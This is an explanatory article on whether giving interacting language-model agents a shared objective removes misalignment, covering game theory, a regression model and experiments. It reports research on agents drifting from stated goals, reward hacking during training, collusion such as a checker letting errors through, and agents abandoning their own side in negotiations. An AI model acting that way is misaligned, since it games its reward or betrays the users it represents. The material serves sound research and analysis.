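# Shared objectives and residual misalignment in interacting language-model agents

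## What it means for language-model agents to share an objective

A language-model agent is a language model that acts over several steps. At each step it reads its instructions and the record so far, takes an action such as editing a file, and reads the result. Developers now run such agents in groups. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) surveys how developers organise and train these teams. One of its examples, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, reportedly coordinates up to 300 sub-agents over 4,000 steps. Agents that work on the same thing with different aims can settle on a result that none of them aimed for and that their users did not want. One proposed remedy is to give them all the same objective.

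### Two editors and one document

Suppose a company has two agents draft a briefing for its board. One, the cutter, has instructions to shorten the text, and the other, the completer, has instructions to leave nothing out. Say the cutter aims for 400 words and the completer for 1,200, and each agent on its turn moves the draft halfway to its own target. Starting from 1,000 words, the cutter brings the draft down to 700, the completer raises it to 950, and the cutter brings it down to 675. After a few more rounds, the draft alternates between about 667 words after each cut and 933 after each addition, and more turns will not bring either agent to its target. If each agent moves the draft only a tenth of the way, the length eventually alternates between about 779 and 821 words, still centered on 800. The board wanted a short text that covered the essentials, but it gets one with details missing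 and padding added.

An *equilibrium* is a state that persists because no agent, acting alone by its own rule or interest, moves away from it. The editors have reached a *biased equilibrium*, which lies systematically away from the target each of them has. *Convergence dynamics of Agent-to-Agent Interactions with Misaligned objectives* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and Earle, 2025) proves that two simplified agents taking turns on a regression problem also reach a biased equilibrium.

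Whether a compromise is a failure depends on what one compares it with, though. *AI-Generated Compromises for Coalition Formation* (2025) also treats each possible text as a point in space and gives each agent its own ideal document. A mediator proposes compromises, and the agents converge on one that has majority support and improves on the text they started with.

### What an agent pursues

Training and prompting both shape an agent's aims. Training gives the model general habits, such as following instructions, and the prompt gives it a specific task. The goal written in the prompt is the agent's *stated objective*, and the goal its behaviour actually serves is its *effective objective*. The *objective gap* between two agents is the difference between their effective objectives, so there can be a gap even when their prompts are identical.

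Researchers can measure how agents' effective objectives differ from their stated ones. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) had models manage a simulated stock portfolio. In one version, the system prompt, the standing instruction at the top of an agent's context, called for low emissions over 32 steps and maximum profit afterwards. An older model, GPT-4o-mini, managed the early part, and newer models continued from its record. Most of them identified profit as the new goal and put new money into profitable stocks, but kept the green stocks that GPT-4o-mini had bought. Among the models tested, all from 2025 or earlier, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to the stated goal within ten steps. This should concern anyone building a team of agents, because the agents constantly read one another's output.

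Whether an agent follows a stated team goal also depends on the goal's wording, its position and what else is in the agent's context. GPT-5-mini followed the profit goal perfectly only when the prompt spelled out that the budget included stocks already held. *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025), an earlier study of the same trading task, found that reminding the agent that profit was its "one and only goal" significantly reduced drift, though every agent tested drifted to some degree. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) gave 14 open-weight models pairs of conflicting instructions. The models followed the first instruction 72% to 95% of the time when both were in one message, but only 23% to 63% of the time when they were in separate messages.

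An effective objective is also inferred from behaviour, and more than one goal can fit the same behaviour. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, point out that any behaviour is optimal for an agent that values all outcomes equally. They count something as an agent if one can predict what it does by ascribing a goal to it. They apply the same test to groups, and a group can pass it with a goal that no member has.

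### Games, payoffs and equilibria

A *game*, in the mathematical sense, consists of players, a set of strategies for each player, and a *payoff* to each player for every combination of strategies. A strategy is a *best response* if no other strategy would give the player a higher payoff, given the other players' strategies. In a *Nash equilibrium*, every player's strategy is a best response to the others'.

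*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) gives an example with two self-driving cars. Each can take the motorway, worth 6, or the beachfront road, worth 2. If both choose the same road, congestion reduces each car's payoff by 3 on the motorway or 2 on the beachfront. The first number in each cell below is the first car's payoff.

| | Second car: motorway | Second car: beachfront |
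|---|---|---|
| **First car: motorway** | 3, 3 | 6, 2 |
| **First car: beachfront** | 2, 6 | 0, 0 |

This is a *mixed-motive game* because the cars' interests partly agree and partly conflict. Congestion hurts both, but each does best with the motorway to itself. A car gets a higher payoff on the motorway whether the other car is also there (3 rather than 2) or not (6 rather than 0). The only Nash equilibrium is therefore for both to take the motorway, with a combined payoff of 6. Splitting up would yield 8, and cars that took turns on the motorway would average 4 each instead of 3.

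If each car now receives the sum of the two payoffs, the result is a *common-payoff game*, in which each outcome gives all players the same payoff.

| | Second car: motorway | Second car: beachfront |
|---|---|---|
| **First car: motorway** | 6, 6 | 8, 8 |
| **First car: beachfront** | 8, 8 | 0, 0 |

With a shared objective, the jam is no longer an equilibrium, because a car that leaves the motorway raises its own payoff from 6 to 8. Even in this favourable case, the cars can fail to coordinate, because the game has two equally good equilibria and the payoffs don't determine which car leaves. If both leave at the same moment, they get 0.

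The two tables also show how easily agents can share an objective in name only. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes identical objectives from symmetric ones. Agents competing for the same prize have symmetric objectives, while agents that win or lose as a team have identical ones. Putting "Get your passenger the best journey" in both cars' prompts produces the first table. Producing the second requires something like "maximise the combined value of both journeys".

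### Three measures of what remains

*Residual misalignment* is the misalignment left once an interaction has settled. Its size depends on what we compare the outcome with. We can compare it with the agents' own goals to see how far each agent ends up from what it was pursuing, as when the cutter is left with 667 words instead of 400. This measures the misalignment that arises between the agents. We can also compare the outcome with the best joint outcome to see how much better the agents could have done together, like the 2 points the cars lose in the jam. Finally, we can compare it with what the users wanted.

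Closing the gap between the agents does not necessarily close the other two. If both editors want a 700-word draft that answers as many of the board's ten questions as possible, they no longer push the length in opposite directions, and the draft settles at 700 words. Suppose this draft tells events in order and answers seven questions. Arranged by theme, it could answer all ten, but that takes two edits, one to regroup the material and one to cut the resulting repetition. If either edit alone lowers the number of questions answered, an agent that judges only its own next edit will make neither. The draft then stays three questions short of the best joint outcome, even though the editors share a goal.

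Suppose the agents find the better arrangement and answer all ten questions. The board is deciding whether to keep a factory open, but nobody thought to include a question about its safety record. One of the editors cut the paragraph on safety because it answered none of the ten questions. The agents have agreed on a goal and done as well as possible by it, but the board still lacks the safety information it needed.

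Sourbut and colleagues prove part of this. They construct a game in which each agent serves its own user perfectly and plays flawlessly, but the only equilibrium is close to the worst result for the users as a group. In another family of games, the users' relative loss stays near its maximum even as the agents' preferences become arbitrarily close to identical. When preferences are exactly identical, the same joint outcome is best for every agent, and whether they reach it depends on how capable they are individually and together.

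### How agents with the same goal fail

Hammond and colleagues sort failures among AI agents by the agents' objectives and by whether people want them to cooperate. *Miscoordination* is a failure to cooperate despite having the same goal. *Conflict* is a failure to cooperate between agents whose goals overlap but differ, and it covers any outcome that could have been better for one agent without being worse for another. *Collusion* is cooperation that people do not want, such as pricing programs acting together to keep prices high. Agents that share a goal have no source of conflict, but they can still miscoordinate or collude.

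In a driving experiment on miscoordination, researchers fine-tuned one copy of GPT-3.5 on the American rule of pulling over to the right for emergency vehicles and another on a convention of pulling over to the left. Both copies saw the same road scenes and were supposed to clear a path. They failed in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the fine-tuning. A similar failure can occur when editing a shared document, even if nobody's aims conflict. *RevGuard* (2026) describes an agent that sets out to change a paper's title while a co-author revises a section of the same file. The agent then writes back the full text it read earlier, which erases the revision.

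GPT-3.5 is an old model, and Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to decrease as agents get better at communicating and at reasoning about each other. More recent evidence partly supports this. In *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?* (2026), agents on one team had to divide up goals without discussion. Seven models produced 8,511 clashes, nearly all over goals, and five of the seven resolved more than 90% of their clashes in the first round. But agreement did not always produce a good plan. Teams using two Gemma 4 models needed about 13.8 steps on average to finish, close to the 13.2 of the optimal assignment, whereas teams using either of two Llama models did worse than a simple greedy procedure without a language model, which needed 16.1.

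Giving agents a common goal works less well as a remedy for collusion, because the common goal can be the cause. Hammond and colleagues' account of collusion includes agents with compatible interests who are "jointly misaligned", and it notes that several methods for making AI safe rely on agents not cooperating. Suppose the company adds a third agent to check the briefing for errors and gives it the editors' goal of getting the document approved. The checker now has a reason to let errors through. Hammond and colleagues also warn that conflict and collusion, unlike miscoordination, may get worse as agents become more capable.

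### Two ways to give agents one objective

The simpler remedy is a *common-goal prompt*, an instruction that gives every agent the same group objective. Based on their model, Cosentino and colleagues recommend that builders write a shared global objective into the prompts and remove whatever makes the agents diverge. Such a prompt is easy to write and anyone can read it, but it changes the stated objective, and the effective objective may not change with it.

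The other remedy is to optimise the agents for a shared score. Developers can test many prompts and keep those that give the team the highest scores, or they can train the agents' weights to raise the score. The goal then need not be stated in words, and the agents' behaviour shifts towards whatever earns a high score.

Training of this kind is usually reinforcement learning, in which the model produces outputs, a scoring procedure gives each a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The reward may come from a second model that has learned human preferences, or from an objective check such as running the code the model wrote (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026, *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization*). The algorithm also needs a standard for what counts as a good score on each task. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), introduced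 in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), derives this standard from the model's rewards for several answers to the same task. An answer's "advantage" is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, sampled 16 answers per question. If 4 of the 16 are correct and earn 1 while the rest earn 0, the average is 0.25, each correct answer has an advantage of about 1.7, and each wrong one about −0.6.

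With several agents, the score can be a *team reward*, a single number computed from their joint result and given to every agent. *MAS-OPD* (2026) describes MAGRPO, a version of GRPO that runs the whole team several times on one task, compares each run's reward with the average across runs, and gives all the agents in a run the same advantage. An agent that contributed nothing or did some harm in a high-scoring run therefore gets the same reinforcement as the one that did the work. The problem of working out how much each agent contributed is called *credit assignment*. Of the 84 works in Zhang's collection, 10 use a purely shared reward and 15 use a mixture of rewards. OpenAI and Anthropic do not disclose in their public documents on Codex and Claude Code whether they train for coordination.

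A team reward avoids the prompt's weakness because it acts on behaviour directly, but it depends on the score measuring what people want. A program can check the answer to a mathematics problem, but Guo and colleagues report that reliable scores are hard to construct for tasks such as writing. They also report that a model in training may find shortcuts when another model does the scoring, which is called reward hacking. They used preference-based rewards for only the final 400 of 1,700 steps in the last stage of training DeepSeek-R1, because longer use risked reward hacking. A team of editors trained on a score for a board briefing would run the same risk.

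## A solvable model of two agents with different targets

A common-goal prompt and a team reward are both meant to close the gap between the agents' effective objectives. How much they help depends on how that gap leads to bad results, which is hard to work out from transcripts of agents editing text. Cosentino and colleagues therefore replace the text with a short list of numbers and the editors with two very small neural networks. This lets them calculate where the agents end up, how far that is from each agent's target, and what changes when a target moves.

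### Regression from examples in a prompt

The agents' task is *in-context linear regression*. A prompt contains pairs of inputs and outputs that follow a hidden rule, and the network has to find the rule from these examples without further training. For example, if the pairs are (1, 2) and (2, 4), the rule is to multiply the input by 2, and this 2 is the rule's *coefficient*. If each input consists of several numbers, the rule multiplies each number by its own coefficient and adds the results to get the output.

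*Gradient descent* finds the coefficients by repeatedly correcting a guess to lower the *loss*, which here is half the sum of the squared prediction errors. Each step calculates the *gradient*, the rate at which the loss changes with the guess, and moves the guess a little in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. If the guess is 0, both predictions are 0, so the errors are −2 and −4. Multiplying each error by its input and adding the results gives a gradient of 1 × (−2) + 2 × (−4) = −10. With a *step size* η of 0.1, the guess rises from 0 to 1. The next two steps take it to 1.5 and 1.75, each halving the remaining distance to 2.

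The examples determine both the target and how strongly each step pulls the guess towards it. Here the gradient is always 5 times the distance from the target, because the squared inputs, 1 and 4, add up to 5. With several coefficients, a matrix S, calculated from the inputs in a similar way, replaces the 5, and the pull can be strong on one coefficient and weak on another.

### How an attention layer takes a gradient step

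Language models are transformers, networks that treat a text as a sequence of tokens and represent each token as a list of numbers. A self-attention layer scores a token against the tokens in the sequence, then updates it by adding information from them in proportion to the scores. Ordinary attention first applies softmax, which turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to 1. *Linear* self-attention uses the raw scores instead. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) proved, by writing down suitable weights, that one linear self-attention layer can carry out exactly one step of gradient descent on a regression problem.

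Cosentino and colleagues use a version of this construction from *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought* (Huang, Wang and Lee, 2025). Each example is one token, and another token holds the current guess. With the right weights, the score between the guess and an example equals the prediction error on that example. The layer multiplies each error by the example's input, adds up the results, and subtracts a small multiple of the total from the guess. For the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) and a guess of 0, the scores are −2 and −4, and the total is (−2 × 1) + (−4 × 2) = −10, which is the gradient calculated above. The layer uses raw scores because errors can be negative, and softmax would make every weight positive.

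Such weights exist, and there is good evidence that training finds them. Von Oswald and colleagues trained single linear layers on random regression problems and got the same loss as one gradient step, with almost identical predictions. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proves that no other weights for such a layer do better on this kind of training problem.

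However, Huang and colleagues prove that a single pass through the layer, which takes one step, leaves a large error when the prompt has few examples relative to the number of coefficients. If the layer writes out its new guess as another token and reads it back in, it can take any number of steps, and the number needed for a nearly exact answer grows only with the logarithm of the number of coefficients. They also prove that training on written-out gradient-descent paths leads to the right weights, provided the initial weights have a suitable form. Cosentino and colleagues trained their agents on paths of this kind.

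### Two agents take turns

Now let two agents, W and U, work on the same guess. Each has its own examples in its prompt, and therefore its own target (w* for W and u* for U) and its own pull (S_W and S_U). W takes the guess u(t) that U left behind, moves it one gradient step towards w*, and hands over the result, w(t+1). U then moves it one step towards u*:

w(t+1) = u(t) − ηS_W(u(t) − w*)

u(t+1) = w(t+1) − ηS_U(w(t+1) − u*)

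The cutter and the completer follow the same equations. Their guess is the length of the draft, and ηS is one half for both.

A case with two coefficients shows an effect that is not visible in the editors' example. Let W's target be (0, 0) and U's be (1, 1). W pulls with strength 4 on the first coefficient and 1 on the second, so S_W = diag(4, 1). U pulls with strength 1 on both, so S_U is the identity matrix. The step size is 0.1 and the starting guess is (0, 0). W goes first and changes nothing, because the guess is already at its target. U then moves the guess a tenth of the way to (1, 1), which gives (0.1, 0.1). W reduces the first coefficient by 40% and the second by 10%, leaving (0.06, 0.09), and U raises the guess to about (0.15, 0.18).

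After many rounds, the guess alternates between about (0.22, 0.53) after U's turn and (0.13, 0.47) after W's. With the step size of 0.005 that Cosentino and colleagues used, the two points would be (0.201, 0.501) and (0.197, 0.499). As the step size shrinks further, both points approach (0.2, 0.5).

### Where the pair settles

To find this point in general, substitute the equation for W's turn into the one for U's:

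u(t+1) = u(t) − η[S_W(u(t) − w*) + S_U(u(t) − u*)] + η²S_U S_W(u(t) − w*)

When η is small, η² is far smaller, and we can ignore the last term. At an equilibrium, u(t+1) equals u(t), so the expression in square brackets must be zero. Writing v for the equilibrium,

S_W(v − w*) + S_U(v − u*) = 0

In other words, the two agents' pulls cancel out. With S = S_W + S_U, solving for v gives

v = S⁻¹(S_W w* + S_U u*)

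Multiplying by S⁻¹ is the matrix version of dividing by S, so v is an average of the two targets, weighted by the agents' pulls. In the example, the first coefficient is (4 × 0 + 1 × 1)/5 = 0.2 and the second is (1 × 0 + 1 × 1)/2 = 0.5.

The errors follow by subtracting each target from v. Let Δ = u* − w* be the objective gap. Then v − u* = −S⁻¹S_WΔ and v − w* = S⁻¹S_UΔ, and the squared lengths of these errors are

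ΔᵀS_W S⁻²S_WΔ for agent U

ΔᵀS_U S⁻²S_UΔ for agent W

where Δᵀ is Δ written as a row, so that each product comes out as a single number. U's error has W's pull in it, and W's error has U's. On the first coefficient, W supplies four fifths of the total pull, so U misses its target by four fifths of the gap and W by only one fifth. On the second, the agents pull equally hard and each misses by half. U's squared error is therefore 0.8² + 0.5² = 0.89, and W's is 0.2² + 0.5² = 0.29.

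Cosentino and colleagues prove that exactly one such equilibrium exists, and that the agents reach it from any starting point, if both pull on every combination of coefficients and the step size is small enough that neither agent alone would overshoot and diverge. Extra turns therefore do not help once the pair has settled. Making both agents pull harder does not help either, because it changes the speed but not the weighted average.

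If only one agent pulls harder, it shifts error onto the other. Raising W's pull on the first coefficient from 4 to 9 would cut W's squared error from 0.29 to 0.26 and raise U's from 0.89 to 1.06. A gap does no damage on a coefficient that only one agent pulls on, because that agent gets its way. This suggests that two agents with very different instructions may work together well if their instructions concern different parts of the job.

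### Smaller gaps and moving targets

Both squared errors are proportional to the square of the gap between the targets, so any reduction in the gap reduces them. If U's target moves from (1, 1) to (0.5, 0.5), the gap halves, the pair settles at (0.1, 0.25), and the squared errors fall to a quarter of what they were, about 0.22 for U and 0.07 for W. With no gap, there is no error. In some other games, a partly shared goal changes nothing until the shared part is large enough. This result is the basis of Cosentino and colleagues' advice to write a shared global objective into the prompts.

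But the formula measures each agent's error from its current target, and in this example the target has moved. Suppose the users wanted (1, 1) all along. The original equilibrium was at a squared distance of 0.89 from that point, and the new one is at 1.37, so the users are worse off even though the agents are closer to agreement. If W's target had moved to (0.5, 0.5) instead, the gap would have shrunk by the same amount, but the equilibrium would have been (0.6, 0.75), at a squared distance of 0.22 from what the users wanted. We therefore can't tell these two cases apart from the size of the gap alone.

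### Which goal the agents share

An obvious candidate for a shared goal is the sum of the two agents' losses. For any guess v, W's loss is ½(v − w*)ᵀS_W(v − w*), and U's has the same form with S_U and u*. The sum is lowest where its gradient, S_W(v − w*) + S_U(v − u*), is zero. The same expression must be zero at the equilibrium, so the two agents settle at the point that minimises the sum of their losses. In the example, the sum is 0.65 at the equilibrium (0.2, 0.5), compared with 0.875 halfway between the targets, 1 at W's target and 2.5 at U's.

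Giving both agents the sum as their common goal would therefore leave the outcome at (0.2, 0.5). The objective gap would be zero and each agent would reach its new target exactly, but that target would be this same point. The only change is that the guess would settle there instead of alternating around it as it does when the steps are large. Likewise, the two editors would leave the draft at 800 words instead of swinging between 667 and 933.

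In the two-car example, replacing each car's payoff with the sum removed the jam because each car chooses its own route, and a selfish car ignores the delay it causes the other. W and U instead both act on the same numbers. When they take small steps in turn, the steps add up to gradient descent on the sum, so they already reach the best joint outcome by that measure, although neither agent has the sum as its goal.

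A shared goal changes the result only if its best point differs from the result the agents would reach without it. The table compares several choices for the example, assuming small steps. The errors are squared distances from the agents' original targets.

| Goal | Settles at | Error for U | Error for W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate targets | (0.2, 0.5) | 0.89 | 0.29 |
| Shared: sum of the two losses | (0.2, 0.5) | 0.89 | 0.29 |
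| Shared: sum of squared distances to the two targets | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Shared: W's target | (0, 0) | 2.00 | 0.00 |
| Shared: U's target | (1, 1) | 0.00 | 2.00 |

All four shared goals reduce the objective gap to zero, but they produce four different mixtures of winners and losers, one of which is identical to that of the original conflict. The model cannot determine which goal a builder should choose, because it has no term for what the users want. If the users want (1, 0), which takes the first coefficient from U's target and the second from W's, none of the goals in the table produces that result.

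The advice to share an objective is therefore incomplete. Prompting two agents to "balance both of your priorities" is close to asking them to pursue the sum of their objectives, which in this model would mostly reproduce the compromise they were already making. A prompt that describes a good result could do more, but only if its author knows what a good result looks like.

### Targets that point the same way

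Cosentino and colleagues also relate the errors to the angle θ between the two targets, treating each target as an arrow from the origin. They divide an agent's error by the combined length of the two targets. When θ is at most 90 degrees and the steps are small, this normalised error lies between α√(1 − cos θ) and β, where α and β depend on the agents' pulls. Neither bound falls as θ grows. From this they conclude that the normalised errors themselves never fall as the angle increases, and they recommend prompts that keep both the gap and the angle small.

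The bounds do not support a claim that strong. At an angle of zero, the lower bound is zero but the upper bound is still β, so any error in between is possible. For example, if W's target is (1, 1) and U's is (2, 2), the targets point in the same direction, but the gap between them is (1, 1), as before. With the same pulls, the squared errors are again 0.29 and 0.89.

A larger angle between the targets can go with a smaller error. Suppose the agents pull equally hard in every direction. If their targets are equally long and 60 degrees apart, each agent's normalised error is about 0.35. If the targets point the same way but one is ten times as long as the other, the error is about 0.45. The error grows steadily with the angle when the targets' lengths are fixed and the agents pull equally hard in every direction, but the general claim needs those conditions.

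Prompts can create the same situation. Suppose two agents are editing a 1,000-word draft, one told to cut it to 400 words and the other to 700. Someone skimming their instructions might well conclude that they share a goal, because both are asked to shorten the text. With equal pulls and small steps, the draft would settle at about 550 words, and each agent would keep undoing the other's edits. A shared direction only helps if the prompts also set the same target length.

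### A helper that changes its target

So far, both targets have stayed fixed. Cosentino and colleagues also prove that if U is a helper that may choose a new target on every turn, it can bring the guess to W's target in a single round.

The helper works backwards from its partner's move. W's step is proportional to W's distance from its target, so anyone who knows the step size and W's pull can recover the target:

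w* = u(t) + (ηS_W)⁻¹(w(t+1) − u(t))

If the step size in the example is 0.1 and the guess starts at (1, 1), W moves it to (0.6, 0.9), a change of −0.4 in the first coefficient and −0.1 in the second. The helper has W's step fractions, 40% of the distance to W's target in the first coefficient and 10% in the second, so it can calculate that the full change is −1 in both and that W's target is (0, 0). The helper's ordinary step covers a tenth of the distance to its own target, so it can move the guess exactly to (0, 0) in one step by using a temporary target ten times as far away in the same direction, at (−5.4, −8.1).

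Mathematically, this resembles Newton's method, which uses the curvature of the loss to reach the minimum in fewer steps. It is also related to the correction terms that designers add to agents' local objectives so that pursuing them serves a common objective. In an experiment with trained agents, Cosentino and colleagues found that three alternating steps with the helper moved W towards its target much faster than W moved alone.

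They stress that the helper needs no "privileged knowledge" of W's target and uses only quantities it can observe during the turn. But they count S_W among those quantities, and S_W comes from the inputs in W's prompt. The helper is therefore given most of what it needs to infer the target, and its inference depends heavily on S_W being correct. If it assumed that W pulled with strength 1 on both coefficients, as the helper itself does, it would read the move from (1, 1) to (0.6, 0.9) as a step towards (−3, 0). It would move the guess there, and after another round with the same mistake the first coefficient would be at 9. Small step sizes also make the calculation sensitive to noise. At 0.005, the helper has to multiply W's move by 200 wherever W's pull is 1, which multiplies any noise in the move by 200 as well.

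The helper also gives up its own goal. In the example, W's squared error falls from 0.29 to 0, while U's distance from its original target (1, 1) rises from 0.89 to 2. The outcome is the same as in the table's row for sharing W's target, but the agents reach it faster. This works well if W has the right target and U is there to assist, as when one agent drafts a text and another polishes it. But if the completer was there because the board needed the details, having it help the cutter reach 400 words removes the reason for using two agents as well as the conflict between them.

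### What the experiments tested

Cosentino and colleagues ran most of their experiments with the trained attention layers. The problems had 10 coefficients and 20 examples per prompt, and the step size was 0.005. To plot the errors against the angle between the targets, they let the agents interact 1,000 times. The final errors rose with the angle, in line with the theory.

A trained layer only approximates a gradient step, which could spoil the predictions. Takanami and Pehlevan (2026), in *An Asymptotic Theory of Chain-of-Thought in In-Context Learning*, analyse a similar layer trained on a limited number of problems. It learns to multiply the gradient by a matrix instead of a single step size, and if there are too few training problems, repeating the step makes the guess worse and worse. By their formula, when the data have no noise and each prompt has twice as many examples as coefficients,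 avoiding this takes more than 3.5 training problems per coefficient. Cosentino and colleagues used 100 problems for 10 coefficients, or 10 per coefficient. The comparison is loose, since Takanami and Pehlevan train on single steps and not on whole paths, but it suggests that the agents had enough training to settle. Both agents also used the same trained layer, so such a distortion would largely cancel out of the equilibrium, because two pulls that balance still balance after multiplication by the same matrix.

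Besides the symmetric case, the researchers prove that under certain conditions one agent can reach its target exactly while the other keeps a lasting error. They also ran GPT-5-mini, a commercial language model from OpenAI, but only on this one-sided case, with 100 runs for each of three kinds of gap: targets at right angles, opposite targets, and targets that differ in scale. The results matched the theory in all three. The disadvantaged agent kept an error even when the targets differed only in scale, which fits the point that a shared direction is not enough.

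These runs are weak evidence of how language-model agents handle conflicting goals. The system prompt described the task as calculating a gradient and gave the formula, and each message contained all the numbers needed. GPT-5-mini returned a list of numbers, and an ordinary program multiplied them by the step size and updated the guess. If the gradients are correct, the equilibrium follows by algebra, no matter what calculates them. The runs show that GPT-5-mini did the arithmetic well enough, but not whether an agent with a goal in its prompt and freedom in how to pursue it would behave the same way.

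The recommendation is also untested. In the model, agents share an objective when their examples have the same target, but no experiment gave two language-model agents a sentence stating a common goal and measured whether their effective objectives moved closer together. Cosentino and colleagues call their work a "mechanistic case study" and say that it does not directly explain how language models collaborate on open-ended writing, reasoning or code.

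### From two attention layers to language-model agents

Applying results from these small networks to full language models relies partly on the idea that language models also learn from their prompts by something like gradient descent. The evidence for that is weak. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, found that in LLaMa-7B, a model trained on ordinary text, the two processes changed the outputs in different ways and were not equally sensitive to the order of the examples. *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (2023) re-examined earlier evidence for the similarity and found that untrained transformers scored as well on it as trained ones, so the scores are poor evidence of something that models acquire in training. Von Oswald and colleagues expected their account to explain only a limited part of a complex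 process.

I would not reject the equilibrium result on these grounds, though, since it needs much less than gradient descent.

Any two agents that take turns on the same piece of work, each correcting a fixed share of the distance to a fixed target, will end up at a weighted average of their targets. This is true even of the editors, which have no attention layers. It matters more whether real agents correct their work this way. An editor might instead leave a draft alone once it is close enough to the target length. If the cutter accepts anything under 850 words and the completer anything over 750, both will stop editing at 800 words, even though their ideal lengths are still far apart.

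The shape of the losses also helps the remedy work in this model. Each agent's loss is like a bowl with a single lowest point, and small steps downhill always lead there. Two agents with the same target therefore always coordinate, and they can't get stuck as the editors did before reaching the better arrangement by theme. The model's result that a zero gap means zero error holds for problems with one lowest point, but few writing or programming tasks are like this.

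Some of the same researchers helped test the assumption of fixed targets more directly. In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) ran more than 2,500 conversations between pairs of language-model agents, including negotiations over hotel rooms, cars and supplies and some medical consultations. Each agent had a role and a private goal. Depending on the model, one agent, usually the customer, dropped its role and took on its partner's in 5% to 70% of the completed negotiations. The switch came after seven or eight turns on average. In one conversation, the customer's agent started talking like the hotel's and proposed a package, which the hotel's agent accepted.

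The researchers tried clearer prompts, telling customer agents that they represented only the customer's interests and were not responsible for the hotel's revenue, but Gemini 2.5 Flash still switched in 64% to 73% of conversations across the different prompts. Making the agents state their role in every message lowered the rate to about 9% among the OpenAI and Anthropic models tested. Current models may do better, since all the models tested date from 2025 or earlier and GPT-5, one of the newest, had among the lowest rates.

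In the model, an agent that switches sides adopts its partner's target. The gap between the targets closes, so the formula predicts no remaining error for either agent. The same is true of the helper, but here nobody intended one agent to serve the other. About 93% of all conversations ended in a completed deal, and Shekkizhar and colleagues counted role switches only among those. Checking whether the two agents had reached agreement would therefore not have revealed that the customer no longer had an agent bargaining for them.

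## What game theory says about agents with the same payoff

In the regression model, two agents with the same target always reach it, because their loss has a single lowest point. Many tasks instead have several options, each of which works only if both agents choose it, such as two file formats or two ways to organise a briefing. Agents with identical payoffs can then settle on a poor option because neither gains by switching alone.

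### Why the best outcome is stable

In a common-payoff game, any joint action, or combination of the players' choices, with the highest payoff is a Nash equilibrium. No player can gain by changing its choice alone, because the result would be another joint action, whose payoff cannot be higher.

Players with the same payoff can start from any joint action and take turns, each changing its choice only when that raises its own payoff. Every change then raises the payoff for everyone, so the players never return to a joint action they have left. If there are finitely many joint actions, the players must eventually stop changing, and they stop only at a Nash equilibrium, where no player can improve by changing alone.

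The proof that the players stop changing their actions doesn't require identical payoffs. It only requires a function of the joint action that rises whenever a player's change raises that player's own payoff. Games with such a function are called ordinal potential games, and *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games* (Apt and Schäfer, 2011) discusses them. The original two-car game is one, and in it the changes that improve each car's own payoff lead to the jam. When the players have a common payoff, the payoff itself is the function, so a change that improves one player's payoff cannot harm the group.

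Turn-taking matters, however, because changes that would each help alone can do harm together, as when both cars leave the motorway at once.

### Stopping at a worse equilibrium

In the next game, two agents each choose A or B, and both receive the payoff in the table.

| | Second agent: A | Second agent: B |
|---|---|---|
| **First agent: A** | 10 | 0 |
| **First agent: B** | 0 | 6 |

If both agents choose B, one that switches alone lowers the payoff from 6 to 0, so they would have to switch together to reach 10. If they start with a mismatch, the result depends on which agent moves first. The payoff rises to 10 if the agent on B switches to A, but only to 6 if the agent on A switches to B, and the pair is then stuck there.

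Sharing payoffs can turn a conflict into this kind of problem. *Theories of Team Agency* (Gold and Sugden, 2007) gives an example based on the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each cooperate or defect. Each gets 8 if both cooperate and 6 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 10 and the other gets 0. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect. If each player instead receives the average of the two payoffs, mutual cooperation gives each 8 and becomes an equilibrium. But mutual defection, which gives each 6, is still an equilibrium, because a player that cooperates alone lowers the average to 5.

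In the two-car game, sharing removed the jam because one car could improve the total by leaving on its own. Here, no player can improve the total by abandoning mutual defection alone. Apt and Schäfer give a game in which no amount of sharing removes the bad equilibrium, so they measure how much sharing is needed to make the best outcome an equilibrium, even if others remain.

### When caution favours the worse option

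A penalty for mismatches does not by itself make B more attractive in the A-or-B game, because the penalty is the same whichever option an agent chose. If the penalty is 30, an agent that thinks its partner is equally likely to choose either option expects −10 from A and −12 from B, so it still prefers A.

Cautious agents favour a worse option when it avoids the penalty. Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, studied a *penalty game* where this happens. The table shows the game with a penalty of 100.

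| | Second agent: 1 | Second agent: 2 | Second agent: 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First agent: 1** | 10 | 0 | −100 |
| **First agent: 2** | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **First agent: 3** | −100 | 0 | 10 |

Claus and Boutilier's agents did not know the payoffs and learned by trial and error. After each round, an agent moved its estimate of an action's value a little towards the payoff it had just received. It chose actions with high estimates more often and experimented less over time. While both agents still choose almost at random, the average payoff is about −30 for options 1 and 3 and about 0.7 for option 2, so both come to prefer option 2. Once both are choosing it, option 2 gives each agent 2 and any other option gives 0, which reinforces the preference. Claus and Boutilier found that the agents were more likely to reach the payoff of 10 when the penalty was smaller.

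In their *climbing game*, the agents improve step by step and still miss the best outcome.

| | Second agent: 1 | Second agent: 2 | Second agent: 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First agent: 1** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
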